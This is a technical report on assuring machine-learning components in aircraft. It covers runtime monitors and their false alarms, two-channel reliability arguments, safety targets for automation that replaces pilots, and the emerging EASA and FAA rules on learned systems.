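The standards body ASTM International describes this arrangement for aircraft in its practice F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021. A designer can use a function that conventional methods cannot fully assure, as long as those methods can assure the parts around it. In *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues describe a taxiing demonstration that succeeded, but only in simulation. A learned function followed the centre line optically, and the runtime assurance could let the function continue, or slow or stop the aircraft.

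The probability of a catastrophe depends on all four parts. Let m be the hourly rate at which the learned function fails dangerously, q the chance that the monitor misses such a failure or detects it too late, and k the chance that a missed failure ends in catastrophe. Let a be the hourly rate of false alarms, and f the chance that the switch or the fallback fails catastrophically when called on. Then

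catastrophes per hour = m × q × k + (m × (1 − q) + a) × f

The table starts from m = 10^-4, q = 10^-3, k = 10^-2, a = 10^-3 and f = 10^-6, and changes one thing at a time.

| Case | From missed failures | From handovers | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10^-6 | None | 10^-6 |
| Starting values | 10^-9 | 1.1 × 10^-9 | 2.1 × 10^-9 |
| A further 1 per cent of detections come too late | 1.1 × 10^-8 | 1.1 × 10^-9 | 1.2 × 10^-8 |
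| A false alarm every 10 hours | 10^-9 | 10^-7 | 10^-7 |
| One handover in 100 is catastrophic | 10^-9 | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-5 |

In the last case, the monitor makes the aircraft eleven times more dangerous than it would be without one. Handing over after a real failure is as risky as leaving the failure alone, so correct alarms don't reduce the risk, and false alarms add to it.

Taxiing suits this design because a stopped aircraft on a taxiway is usually safe. An aircraft on approach can go around while it has enough height and fuel. A function that keeps an aircraft under control in flight cannot be paused, so its fallback must be able to fly the aircraft. Schweiger and colleagues cite the view that runtime assurance is possible only where a traditional algorithm exists for the problem and can reliably judge the learned function's behaviour, but engineers often turn to machine learning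 because no such algorithm exists.

Pai's braking system shows how little time a system may have to detect a sign. At 30 knots, an aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's assumed reaction time of 3 seconds and needs another 20 metres to stop. If the system must detect a sign from 85 metres away, it has about 1.2 seconds to do so. A warning after 2 seconds would count as a detection in a test of the network, but the aircraft would stop 12 metres beyond the sign.

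### What false alarms cost

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, reset a data connection. This blanked the main instrument displays for a while, at what Littlewood and Rushby describe as the gravest point of the emergency.

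Suppressing false alarms can be just as dangerous. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever had the higher health rating. The computer in use generated correct commands but could not send them. Another device measured the fuel independently and could warn of a low level, but the warning system discarded its warnings unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms.

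The A340's monitor also measured the wrong thing, the fuel level in the tanks that feed the engines. A low level there appears late, whereas checking how the fuel was distributed could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight. Researchers therefore recommend that a monitor check the safety properties of the whole system instead of one component's detailed requirements, which may contain the mistake.

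A designer can usually trade missed failures for false alarms by moving the monitor's limit, but has to know both rates. The miss rate is harder to measure, because it can be observed only when the learned function fails. In the table's starting case, the function fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000. To show that miss rate with 95 per cent confidence, the monitor would have to catch about 3,000 failures in a row. Collecting that many in flight would take about 30 million hours, as long as directly testing the function and monitor together for a failure rate of 10^-7 per hour.

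Engineers could create failures artificially, but these might be easier to detect than the ones that occur in service. The National Academies point out the same weakness in tests of detectors trained to recognize unfamiliar inputs.

### One measured channel and one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid measuring how often the two channels fail together. Their idea came from the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim its design is perfect, meaning it will never cause a critical failure however long it operates.

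Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. The system therefore fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, and the probability of this is at most

p_A × p_B

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here, although it was not for two fallible programs. When one fallible program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. But whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next, so once the two probabilities are known, A's failure on a particular demand is no evidence about whether B is perfect.

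In practice assessors have to estimate the two probabilities. If A failed in a test, they might suspect that the developers of both channels had misunderstood what the system was for. Littlewood and Rushby account for such doubts by adding a separate probability C that a common cause makes both channels fail, which gives an overall bound of about C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 10^-3 for p_A (from realistic testing), 10^-2 for p_B and 10^-5 for C, which gives 2 × 10^-5. If p_A and p_B were both 10^-4, their product would be only 10^-8, but the total would still be about 10^-5 because of C.

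*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) addresses the same difficulty without assuming that the assessor's beliefs about the two channels are independent. One of its results lets an assessor multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 10^-4, and 90 per cent sure that p_B is, can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below 10^-8. A doubt of 15 per cent is far too large for a catastrophic failure condition.

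For aircraft, Littlewood and Rushby apply the argument to a complex channel that operates continuously and a simple monitor that raises an alarm. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × p_B, where F is the complex channel's failure rate, p_B is the chance that the monitor is imperfect, and M covers anything the two share, such as a sensor. They expect good design to make M much smaller than C. Suppose the complex channel is a network that fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, and assessors put p_B at 10^-4, the lowest value that Littlewood and Rushby call credible. Then F × p_B is 10^-9 per hour. Showing by testing that the network meets its 10^-5 rate would take 300,000 failure-free hours, instead of the 3 billion needed to show a rate of 10^-9 for the network alone.

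This is the most promising route to the target so far, but the 10^-9 has an unusual meaning because every aircraft of the type carries the same monitor. The 10^-4 chance that the monitor is imperfect therefore applies once to the whole fleet, not separately to each aircraft. If the monitor is perfect, no undetected failures occur apart from those in M. If it is imperfect, the bound allows one undetected failure every 100,000 hours, or 900 over a fleet's 90 million hours, although authorities would ground the aircraft long before that many occurred.

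No one can confirm the 10^-4 probability that the monitor is imperfect by counting past monitors. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini used for development methods, an assessor with no other evidence would need a record of about 10,000 similar monitors, all of them perfect. The figure has to rest on the monitor's simplicity and on proof that it matches its specification. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose faults, if it has any, almost never cause a failure. It is easier to believe that real software is quasi-perfect than that it is perfect, but the problem of dependence between the assessor's beliefs remains.

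The product also leaves out false alarms and the fallback. If a false alarm could be catastrophic, Littlewood and Rushby would want the chance that the monitor has a flaw that could cause one to be about 10^-6. They would accept about 10^-3 if tests also showed that a monitor with such a flaw would rarely raise a false alarm.

### Why a simple monitor is better than a second network

The argument fails if the second channel is another network that interprets images. Nobody can plausibly claim that such a network will never make a critical mistake, so p_B would be close to 1 and the bound would be little better than the first network's failure rate. A second network might catch many mistakes, but engineers would have to measure how many, which brings back the problem of testing for joint failures.

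Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, proposes checking learned systems with several small monitors that contain the written rules of safe flight. Checking an action is often much easier than choosing it. For example, a program that decides when to lower the landing gear needs to plan the approach, while a monitor only has to check that the wheels are down when they must be. Unlike a neural network, the monitor has explicit requirements, so engineers can use conventional methods to look for faults in it and perhaps prove that it has none.

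The advantage is greatest where the rule uses quantities that ordinary instruments measure, such as height, speed and rate of descent. A monitor could also check a network's estimate of the runway's position against satellite navigation and an airport database. It might detect a 100-metre error but not a 5-metre one, so it would help only if the smaller error was harmless.

For other tasks, such as recognising a truck across the road, the monitor has to solve the same perception problem as the network. Rushby argues that a monitor would surely have prevented several fatal crashes of partly automated cars, because it would only have had to check that nothing was in the way. A radar that stopped the car for every solid object would need no learning, but it would also stop the car for signs and bridges, and Rushby warns that false alarms are dangerous as well as annoying. No simple rule distinguishes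 a vehicle from a reflection when a grey shape appears on a wet runway, and if engineers train a network to decide, they can no longer claim that the monitor may be perfect.

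## Should a system that replaces a pilot meet the same target?

The derivation of the 10^-9 target counted only the tenth of accidents that aircraft systems had caused, not those due to human error, severe weather and other causes. Harper objected that this division assumes a pilot at the controls. When regulators adopted it, most control systems were mechanical and hydraulic. They carried the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and the pilot dealt with wind, terrain and other traffic.

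Computers can now generate their own commands, so a system can cause accidents that only a pilot or an air traffic controller could have caused before. If an automatic system misjudges a tailwind and lands too fast, the accident belongs to the nine tenths of accidents that the calculation does not cover. Harper thought regulators might have to reconsider their assumption, but he did not propose a new target. He also noted that the automatic flight systems of 2000 already met one definition of an intelligent system.

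### Giving the pilot's share to the automation

His figures can be used to work out a target for a system that takes over everything the pilot did. The nine tenths amount to 9 × 10^-7 accidents per hour. If 100 new failure conditions share this equally, each may occur 9 × 10^-9 times per hour, nine times the present limit.

But the starting figure is decades old. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025. If flights last two hours on average, that is about 8.9 × 10^-8 fatal accidents per flight hour. The rate for all accidents, including tail strikes and other events that cause major damage but no deaths, was 1.27 per million flights.

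| Accidents counted | Rate per hour | Limit per condition, 100 conditions | Limit per condition, 1,000 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents, historical figure | 10^-6 | 9 × 10^-9 | 9 × 10^-10 |
| All accidents, 2021 to 2025 | 6.4 × 10^-7 | 5.7 × 10^-9 | 5.7 × 10^-10 |
| Fatal accidents, 2021 to 2025 | 8.9 × 10^-8 | 8.0 × 10^-10 | 8.0 × 10^-11 |

With the current rate of fatal accidents and 100 conditions, the result is close to the 10^-9 that regulators already use. The match is a coincidence, because the larger share and the safer record cancel out. Harper's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the derivation, but it does not show that the target is too strict or too lenient.

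The calculation also assumes that the pilot was responsible for the whole nine tenths. Some of those accidents came from mistakes by controllers or mechanics, and some from weather that no decision could have overcome, which is Harper's environmental limit. Excluding these would reduce the automation's allowance. The number of conditions is a guess too, since nobody has listed all the ways a substitute for a pilot's judgement could destroy an aircraft. The calculation also requires the automation only to match past safety.

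### How often pilots fail

The share of accidents due to crews depends on which accidents an analyst counts and how they assign blame. In one count, human error caused 79 per cent of fatal accidents in the United States in 2006, but private flying accounts for most fatal accidents there. An accident can also have several causes. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 per cent of accidents in 2025, and that rigid obstacles near runways probably made some survivable accidents fatal. At Warsaw, for example, investigators blamed the crew for an overrun that ended at an embankment.

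Pilots make small errors far more often than they crash. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the chance that a control-room operator misreads a label and selects the wrong switch at about 3 in 1,000. If a pilot made 20 such selections an hour with the same reliability, he or she would make an error about every 17 hours. Fatal accidents happen about once in 11 million hours, so nearly all of these errors must be harmless or corrected in time. A network that misreads 3 images in 1,000 may be less safe than the pilot, because its errors may last longer and nobody may be there to correct them.

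Aviation medicine sets a numerical limit for pilots. Slides published by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, give a target of one fatal accident from medical causes in 10^9 hours. The reasoning, which resembles the JAA's, starts from a goal of 10^-7 fatal accidents per hour, allows crews to cause a tenth of them, and allows medical incapacitation to cause a tenth of the crews' share. In an aircraft with two pilots, each may become incapacitated once in a million hours, or about 1 per cent per year. This rate is a thousand times the target, but it is acceptable because only about one incapacitation in ten is expected to happen close to the ground, and the other pilot is expected to fail to take over in only one in a hundred of those cases.

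Actual rates of incapacitation are below that limit. *Endogenous Risk Factors of Cardiovascular Diseases (CVDs) in Military Professionals* gives a rate of up to 0.45 per million flight hours for medical causes. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a study of single-pilot flying for EASA, gives a rate ten times lower, which appears to be a mistake.

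They also describe American records from 1980 to 1989, in which 51 pilots became incapacitated on scheduled airline flights and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in aircraft with one pilot. By the zero-failure formula, 51 successes support only the claim that the failure rate is at most about 6 per cent, so even this record cannot confirm the rate of one in a hundred that the medical limit assumes.

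A machine could replace the second pilot for this purpose if it failed to take over in no more than one critical case in a hundred. Engineers could test that with about 300 simulated cases. But many problems are less obvious than a collapse. European pilots surveyed for the same project reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague, apparently including severe fatigue, about twice per 1,000 flight hours. If every such case were fatal unless someone stepped in, the machine could fail in no more than one case in two million. Most cases are surely less dangerous than that, but nobody knows by how much.

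### Recoveries that no statistic records

Crews also save aircraft from failures and bad weather, and a crew that deals with a problem early may never report it. Suppose equipment and weather create dangerous situations at a rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour, and crews recover from 99 per cent of them. The rest cause 4 × 10^-8 accidents per hour. If the crews' own mistakes cause another 5 × 10^-8, the total is 9 × 10^-8, about the present rate.

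A machine that never made a mistake of its own but recovered from only 97 per cent of these situations would have 1.2 × 10^-7 accidents per hour, a third more than the crews. Engineers cannot predict this from accident records, which would look the same if dangerous situations were ten times rarer and crews recovered from only 90 per cent of them. To compare the machine with the crew, engineers would need to know how often such situations arise, including those that end without an accident.

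### Parity with the pilot

One proposal is that automation should be at least as safe as the pilots it replaces. EASA has already commissioned a study applying this standard to a smaller change, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other sleeps. Manufacturers proposed this for long flights, with extra automation to support the pilot who stays awake. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) used surveys, interviews and simulator experiments to assess the change, and concluded that it could not currently be shown to be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit.

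Much of what the missing pilot contributes is hard to specify. Pilots can notice a colleague's sweating, change in skin colour or illogical action and ask about it, although in an earlier simulation they took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect all forms of incapacitation. In one of their experiments, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. A pilot who has just woken may also be impaired for up to 35 minutes.

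The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned support systems, so the study shows a lack of evidence for equivalence, not that accidents would increase. EASA adds that the reference for this conclusion is the current cockpit design. IFALPA, an international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further and argues that automation cannot compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members have an interest in keeping two pilots, and the study does not rule out a future system that could safely replace one.

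A parity standard must also specify which pilots the machine has to match. In 2025 the accident rate was 7.86 per million flights for airlines based in Africa and 0.16 for those in North Asia, although differences in airports and aircraft probably explain part of the gap. The standard would also become stricter over time. There was an average of one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

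Even matching the safety of today's aircraft would still be hard to demonstrate. A manufacturer would need about 34 million flight hours without a fatal accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated airliner has them no more often than today's aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would take 11 years to fly those hours. Rushby describes a way to begin flying sooner, in which an authority needs confidence only in the next six months because a new type has few aircraft at first. Each period without a failure then supports permission for the next. But the argument depends on strong initial confidence that the software has no faults, which is hard to justify for a learned component.

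### One design error in every aircraft

Others would keep the 10^-9 target because every aircraft of a type carries the same software. Rushby puts the combined operational life of a type at about 10^9 hours, so a failure condition at 10^-9 per hour would occur about once. It would occur about nine times at 9 × 10^-9, the rate Harper's old figures would allow, and passengers would probably not accept nine crashes from the same design error.

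But authorities would probably not let the same accident keep happening. Suppose pilots cause 10^-7 fatal accidents per hour, or nine over a fleet's 90 million hours. Suppose also that a machine has a 90 per cent chance of being free of dangerous faults and a 10 per cent chance of having a fault that causes 10^-6 fatal accidents per hour. If nobody intervened, the machine would also cause nine accidents on average. If authorities grounded the fleet after the second accident, the average would fall to about 0.2. Engineers can then correct the fault in every aircraft, but they have no equivalent way to correct all pilots at once.

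Grounding the fleet would come too late if the same event triggered the fault in many aircraft at once. For instance, false satellite navigation signals can mislead every aircraft in an area, and IATA reports that such incidents rose by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The case for a stricter target is therefore strongest for faults that could affect many flights within hours.

Supporters of 10^-9 also argue that the public will tolerate fewer deaths from a machine's mistakes than from a pilot's. Authorities grounded the whole 737 MAX fleet after the second crash, which they would not do after an error by one crew. But they had a practical reason to ground the other aircraft, which had the same fault, so the grounding is weak evidence of how much safer than a pilot the public would want a machine to be.

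### Targets by class and exposure

Regulators already accept different failure probabilities for different aircraft. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) covers small aeroplanes, and EASA's *Means of Compliance with the Special Condition VTOL* (2021) covers aircraft that take off vertically, including air taxis.

| Aircraft | Limit per hour for each catastrophic condition |
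|---|---|
| Single piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10^-6 |
| Several piston engines or one turbine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10^-7 |
| Heavier small aeroplanes | 10^-8 |
| Commuter aeroplanes | 10^-9 |
| Vertical take-off, basic category, up to 1 passenger | 10^-7 |
| Vertical take-off, basic category, 2 to 6 passengers | 10^-8 |
| Vertical take-off, basic category, 7 to 9 passengers | 10^-9 |
| Vertical take-off, commercial passenger flights or flights over congested areas | 10^-9 |

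For the smallest aeroplanes, the FAA used the JAA's method with different figures. Fatal accidents in poor visibility happened about once in 10,000 hours, systems caused a tenth of them, and the FAA assumed ten catastrophic conditions. The result is 10^-4 × 0.1 / 10 = 10^-6 per hour for each condition.

In their study of single-pilot flight, Rutten and colleagues explain that regulators allow one pilot in small aeroplanes partly because fewer people can die in an accident. The number of occupants explains only part of the difference in targets, which also reflects the poorer safety record of private flying. A condition with a probability of 10^-6 per hour in an aeroplane carrying four people causes up to 4 × 10^-6 deaths per hour, while one at 10^-9 in an airliner carrying 200 causes up to 2 × 10^-7. The lighter aeroplane may therefore have 20 times as many deaths per hour from each condition,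 and each occupant bears 1,000 times the risk.

That record makes small aeroplanes a more realistic place to start using learned systems. Showing that a system has fewer than one fatal accident in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 failure-free hours, which is feasible. Those hours would have to include the same poor visibility. A system that only matched this record would still be far too dangerous for an airline.

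Drones have nobody on board, so their safety targets concern people on the ground. The *Specific Operations Risk Assessment*, a method that European drone regulators use, aims for no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. If a drone flies over empty country and only one loss of control in 1,000 kills someone, it can lose control once every 1,000 hours and still meet the target. The same drone would need to be far more reliable over a crowd.

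Exposure also explains why an air taxi with few seats may need the airliner's target. Suppose 10,000 air taxis each fly 1,000 hours a year, and each has 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. If each condition occurs at a rate of 10^-8 per flight hour, the fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures a year, many of them over cities, compared with about one at 10^-9.

### Air France 447

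Whatever the target, some emergencies leave no option that anyone could certify as safe. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured airspeed on an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2018), a report for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, including Rushby, use the accident to ask what automation should do when nobody can take over.

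Current automation disconnects when it meets conditions beyond its certified capability, and safety assessments mostly assume that returning control to the pilots is safe. A system that replaces a pilot has to keep flying the aircraft in those conditions. It must also work for much longer than some current functions, whose safety assessments may cover only the few minutes of a landing. If a function is critical for 120 minutes instead of 3, it has 40 times as long to fail.

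At cruising altitude, an airliner has only a narrow range of safe speeds, so no way of flying without airspeed data is truly safe. The recommended procedure is to hold pitch and thrust constant. Alves and colleagues suggest that automation could do this, perhaps somewhat better than a crew, because it could also use the last reliable air data and the current ground speed. Nobody could certify the result as safe, but it might still be the best action available. Alves and colleagues give a similar example from 1989, when the pilots of United Airlines flight 232 lost all hydraulic power and steered with engine thrust.

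They propose lower certification requirements for such cases, under the heading "never give up". Once in this mode, the system should try to land as soon as possible, and air traffic control should treat the flight as an emergency. The lower requirements are reasonable because a manoeuvre that fails half the time is better than disconnecting if disconnection would fail more often. Engineers should therefore compare the manoeuvre's failure rate with those of the available alternatives instead of with the 10^-9 target.

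Alves and colleagues warn that a manufacturer might use the lower standard to avoid proper certification for difficult but foreseeable conditions, and that the aircraft might enter the emergency mode when nothing is wrong. The ordinary target would still limit how often the second error could happen. If the mode ends in catastrophe one time in ten, the system may enter it by mistake no more than once in 100 million hours to stay within 10^-9 per hour. Alves and colleagues want to prevent such errors with monitors that check whether the aircraft is following the rules of safe flight, but those monitors would have to work even when the sensors are wrong, as happened on Air France 447.

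## What do aviation regulators now require of learned systems?

As of September 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has a rule in force written specifically for learned systems. Rule 25.1309 and its probability limits still apply, and an applicant has to agree with the authority on how to show that a learned component meets them. EASA is writing general rules before it has much experience approving such components, while the FAA is working from individual projects towards general policy.

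### EASA's drafts

EASA develops its ideas in non-binding concept papers and then turns them into formal proposals. It published the first of these proposals, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. AVweb reported from an EASA conference in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

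| Document | Position in September 2026 | Levels of AI authority | Kinds of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Published guidance | 1 and 2 | Supervised and unsupervised learning |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Awaiting EASA's responses to comments | 1 and 2 | Supervised and unsupervised learning |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft; comments closed on 12 August | 1, 2 and 3 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
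| Second proposal | Still to come | To follow from the first | To follow from the first |

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA is starting with supervised and unsupervised learning and has left reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and generative AI for later rules. In supervised learning, developers give the correct answer for each training example. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for patterns without being given answers. A program trained by reinforcement learning tries out actions and receives a score for the results. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from stored facts and rules.

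EASA's first proposal sets out a generic framework, and the second is to connect it to the existing rules for separate domains. EASA's terms of reference list regulations on air taxis, pilot licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes among those the second proposal may amend. The second proposal matters to manufacturers because, until EASA completes it, the framework has no direct connection to the certification of an airliner's systems.

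None of these documents provides for a component that keeps learning in flight. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that developers must train a model offline and introduce any new version through a controlled, documented change. Most aviation researchers likewise study frozen networks.

### Levels of authority

EASA classes a system by how much it decides for itself. The examples below apply its levels to an approach and landing.

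| Level | Division of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system helps a person perceive the situation | It outlines the runway on a display |
| 1B | The system helps a person choose | It recommends going around |
| 2A | The system acts towards the person's goal, under full oversight | It flies a go-around that the pilot has requested |
| 2B | The system and the person share a goal and divide the work | It handles the descent while the pilot deals with a fault, and each can propose a change |
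| 3A | The system decides, and a person can step in | It lands while someone on the ground waits for an alert |
| 3B | The system decides, and nobody can step in | It lands with no human supervision |

Level 0 covers systems that process information in the background and have no part in a decision.

A system with little authority can still be dangerous if it fails. A level 1 system that showed the runway in the wrong place in fog could contribute to a crash, while a level 3 system that sorted maintenance records might never endanger anyone. EASA therefore treats the effect on safety as a separate criterion, as it does for other systems.

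Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and approvals at 3B only in 2050. If so, the systems Harper asked about, which make their own decisions in flight control, could get approval in Europe in 2035 at the earliest, and only if a person can override them. EASA's June 2026 draft already discusses such systems, and when releasing it, EASA (2026) described operations in which the human user might be remote or absent.

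mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the draft's opening chapters, describes two ways to supervise such operations. In the first, a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert. In the second, an independent system takes over the supervising role. Both need a reliable way of recognising trouble. The second also resembles a runtime monitor and has the same weakness, because its designers must be able to define what trouble looks like.

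### Where learning assurance asks for numbers

EASA's learning assurance sets objectives that an applicant must meet when preparing the data, training the model and checking the result. For a learned component, developers must give evidence about the data and about the model's performance on unseen cases, instead of linking requirements to code as they would for ordinary software. Several objectives in Issue 02 involve measurements.

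| Subject | What the applicant has to provide |
|---|---|
| Generalisation, before testing (LM-04) | A quantified limit on how much worse the model may do on new data |
| Performance (LM-09) | The trained model's results on a separate test set |
| Generalisation, after testing (LM-14) | A check of the earlier limit against the test results |
| Stability and robustness | Evidence that small changes in the input do not upset the answer, and that the model copes with adverse conditions |
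| Operational design domain | The range of each condition in which the model has to work, and data that cover it |
| Monitoring in service | Measures of performance, limits on them and records of any deviation |

None of these objectives sets a failure probability for a model, so the applicant has to derive the required performance from the aircraft's safety assessment, as Pai did for the network that reads "No Entry" signs. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) asks for "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment" and for evidence that the model reaches an appropriate level of performance. Two networks that meet the same objectives may therefore have very different error rates, because the safety assessment may require different performance from each.

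The first generalisation objective is difficult to meet from theory because the usual bounds for large networks are too loose to be useful. For now, EASA accepts a bound based on separate test data. Suppose a runway detector may miss the runway on at most 1 in 1,000 approaches, and it misses on 10 of 20,000 independent test approaches. At 95 per cent confidence, its true miss rate is at most about 0.85 in 1,000, so the detector passes.

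This solves the problem only for modest targets, and it makes the objective set before testing less informative. A developer can state in advance how many test approaches it will use and how many misses it will allow, but these numbers describe the planned test and give no independent reason to expect the network to pass.

EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods of meeting the objectives on generalisation, data and robustness. According to the project's report, several areas of the concept papers need further research to find efficient means of compliance. An applicant can therefore know what it has to show but not which method EASA will accept.

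### Covering the domain and estimating the failure rate

The operational design domain plays a larger role for a learned component than for ordinary software. According to mefby, EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot trace a model's answer to a rule in the code, but they can at least establish that the model produced it under conditions they had prepared the model for.

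Stefani (2026) reports that EASA expects applicants to demonstrate the "completeness" of this domain. Suppose engineers describe it with eight quantities, such as visibility, the sun's height and the aircraft's distance from the runway, and divide each into five ranges. That gives 5^8, or 390,625, combinations. Ten approaches per combination would total 3.9 million, and many combinations are so rare that engineers would have to simulate them. Even then, the data would be complete only for the eight quantities chosen. If nobody had listed dirt on the lens, for example, the table of combinations would not show that it was missing.

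Werner (2026) points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that developers receive no further guidance on defining the domain, and proposes a framework for doing so. The definition matters because a domain described too coarsely is easy to cover. If the domain were described by three quantities instead of eight, the same applicant would need only 1,250 approaches.

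Complete coverage can also make the estimated failure rate inaccurate. Suppose 1 per cent of approaches in service are in fog, but engineers use fog in 20 per cent of test cases to study it properly. The detector misses one runway in 1,000 in fog and one in 100,000 otherwise. Its average miss rate is about 2.1 × 10^-4 in the test but would be about 2 × 10^-5 in service. If the limit were 10^-4, the applicant would fail on the test average even though the detector would meet the limit in service.

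Engineers can correct for this by weighting each result by how often the condition occurs in service, which requires the operational profile as well as the domain. They may know the weight well for fog at large airports but much less well for an unusual reflection. Any error in a weight changes the claimed failure rate in proportion.

### What monitoring in service can reveal

EASA wants operators to keep measuring a model's performance after approval, so that they notice if conditions drift away from the training data. mefby adds that the June 2026 draft would also let developers collect experience in "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real flights without influencing them.

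Suppose 100 aircraft carry a system in this way and each flies 1,500 hours a year, for a total of 300,000 hours after two years. If the system had not failed in that time, the record would support a failure rate of no more than 10^-5 per hour at 95 per cent confidence, which is the limit for a major failure condition. Shadow operations could therefore produce the evidence required at this severity before anyone relies on the system.

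They would reveal little about rarer failures. At a true failure rate of 10^-4 per hour, the fleet would have about 15 failures a year. At a rate of 10^-7 per hour, the first failure would take 67 years on average.

These figures also assume that someone notices every failure. Engineers could check a camera that looks for other aircraft against the positions those aircraft transmit. But if the camera missed a glider without a transmitter, there might be no record of the glider at all. The monitoring programme would therefore be least able to detect when the camera had missed the aircraft it is most useful for finding.

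### A cap on severity

EASA's most important restriction at present is on how serious the effects of a learned component's failure may be. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it did not expect to accept learned components at development assurance levels A or B, which cover catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions, until there was more experience with them. EASA told Halldale that the first formal proposal also limits how critical an AI system may be initially.

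A cap at level C largely avoids the problem of demonstrating ultra-high reliability. With a long trial, a manufacturer can support a claim to meet the probability limit for a major failure condition, but not the limit for a hazardous one. EASA has not given this reason for the cap, but the cap falls close to the point where testing becomes impractical.

The June 2026 draft would relax the requirements in one respect. As mefby describes it, an applicant could ask for a "net safety benefit" if its system would make operations safer overall. A board within EASA could then lower the required assurance level by one step, though not below a set minimum and not for the most catastrophic conditions.

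The reasoning is similar to that for Air France 447, where an uncertified action might have been better than none. If a warning system would prevent accidents, delaying it to gather more evidence also leads to deaths. But a lower assurance level makes development less rigorous and does not by itself change the probability limit in 25.1309. It also reduces the evidence for the expected benefit. An applicant would need a convincing estimate of that benefit before EASA would accept less evidence about the system.

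### The FAA's approach

The FAA usually deals with a new technology through issue papers. An issue paper records a question that the existing rules do not settle for a particular project, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the resolution. The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general guidance on machine learning. This lets it fit its requirements to a real aircraft function, but issue papers are usually confidential, so another company cannot easily find out what the FAA accepted.

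In a July 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguished "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. It planned to proceed in small steps, beginning where a failure would do less harm. Both positions are close to EASA's, but the FAA has no equivalent of EASA's detailed list of objectives. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes the two authorities' policies as complementary but different, and recommends steps towards either a common approach or a practical way for the two policies to coexist. Without either, a manufacturer that sells aircraft in both the US and Europe may have to prepare two sets of evidence for one network.

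Industry committees from the American body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a common standard for developing learned components, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It is meant to do for these components what DO-178C does for software. The standard was still a draft in 2025, and its first version was to cover only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. Reinforcement learning, which EASA's latest concept paper already discusses, would have to be covered in a later version. EASA's paper of September 2026 does not mention the standard.

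Britain's Military Aviation Authority has issued separate guidance on AI in safety-related systems, including those that influence an aircraft's flight path. The guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), creates no new requirements.

### Demonstrations and the first approvals

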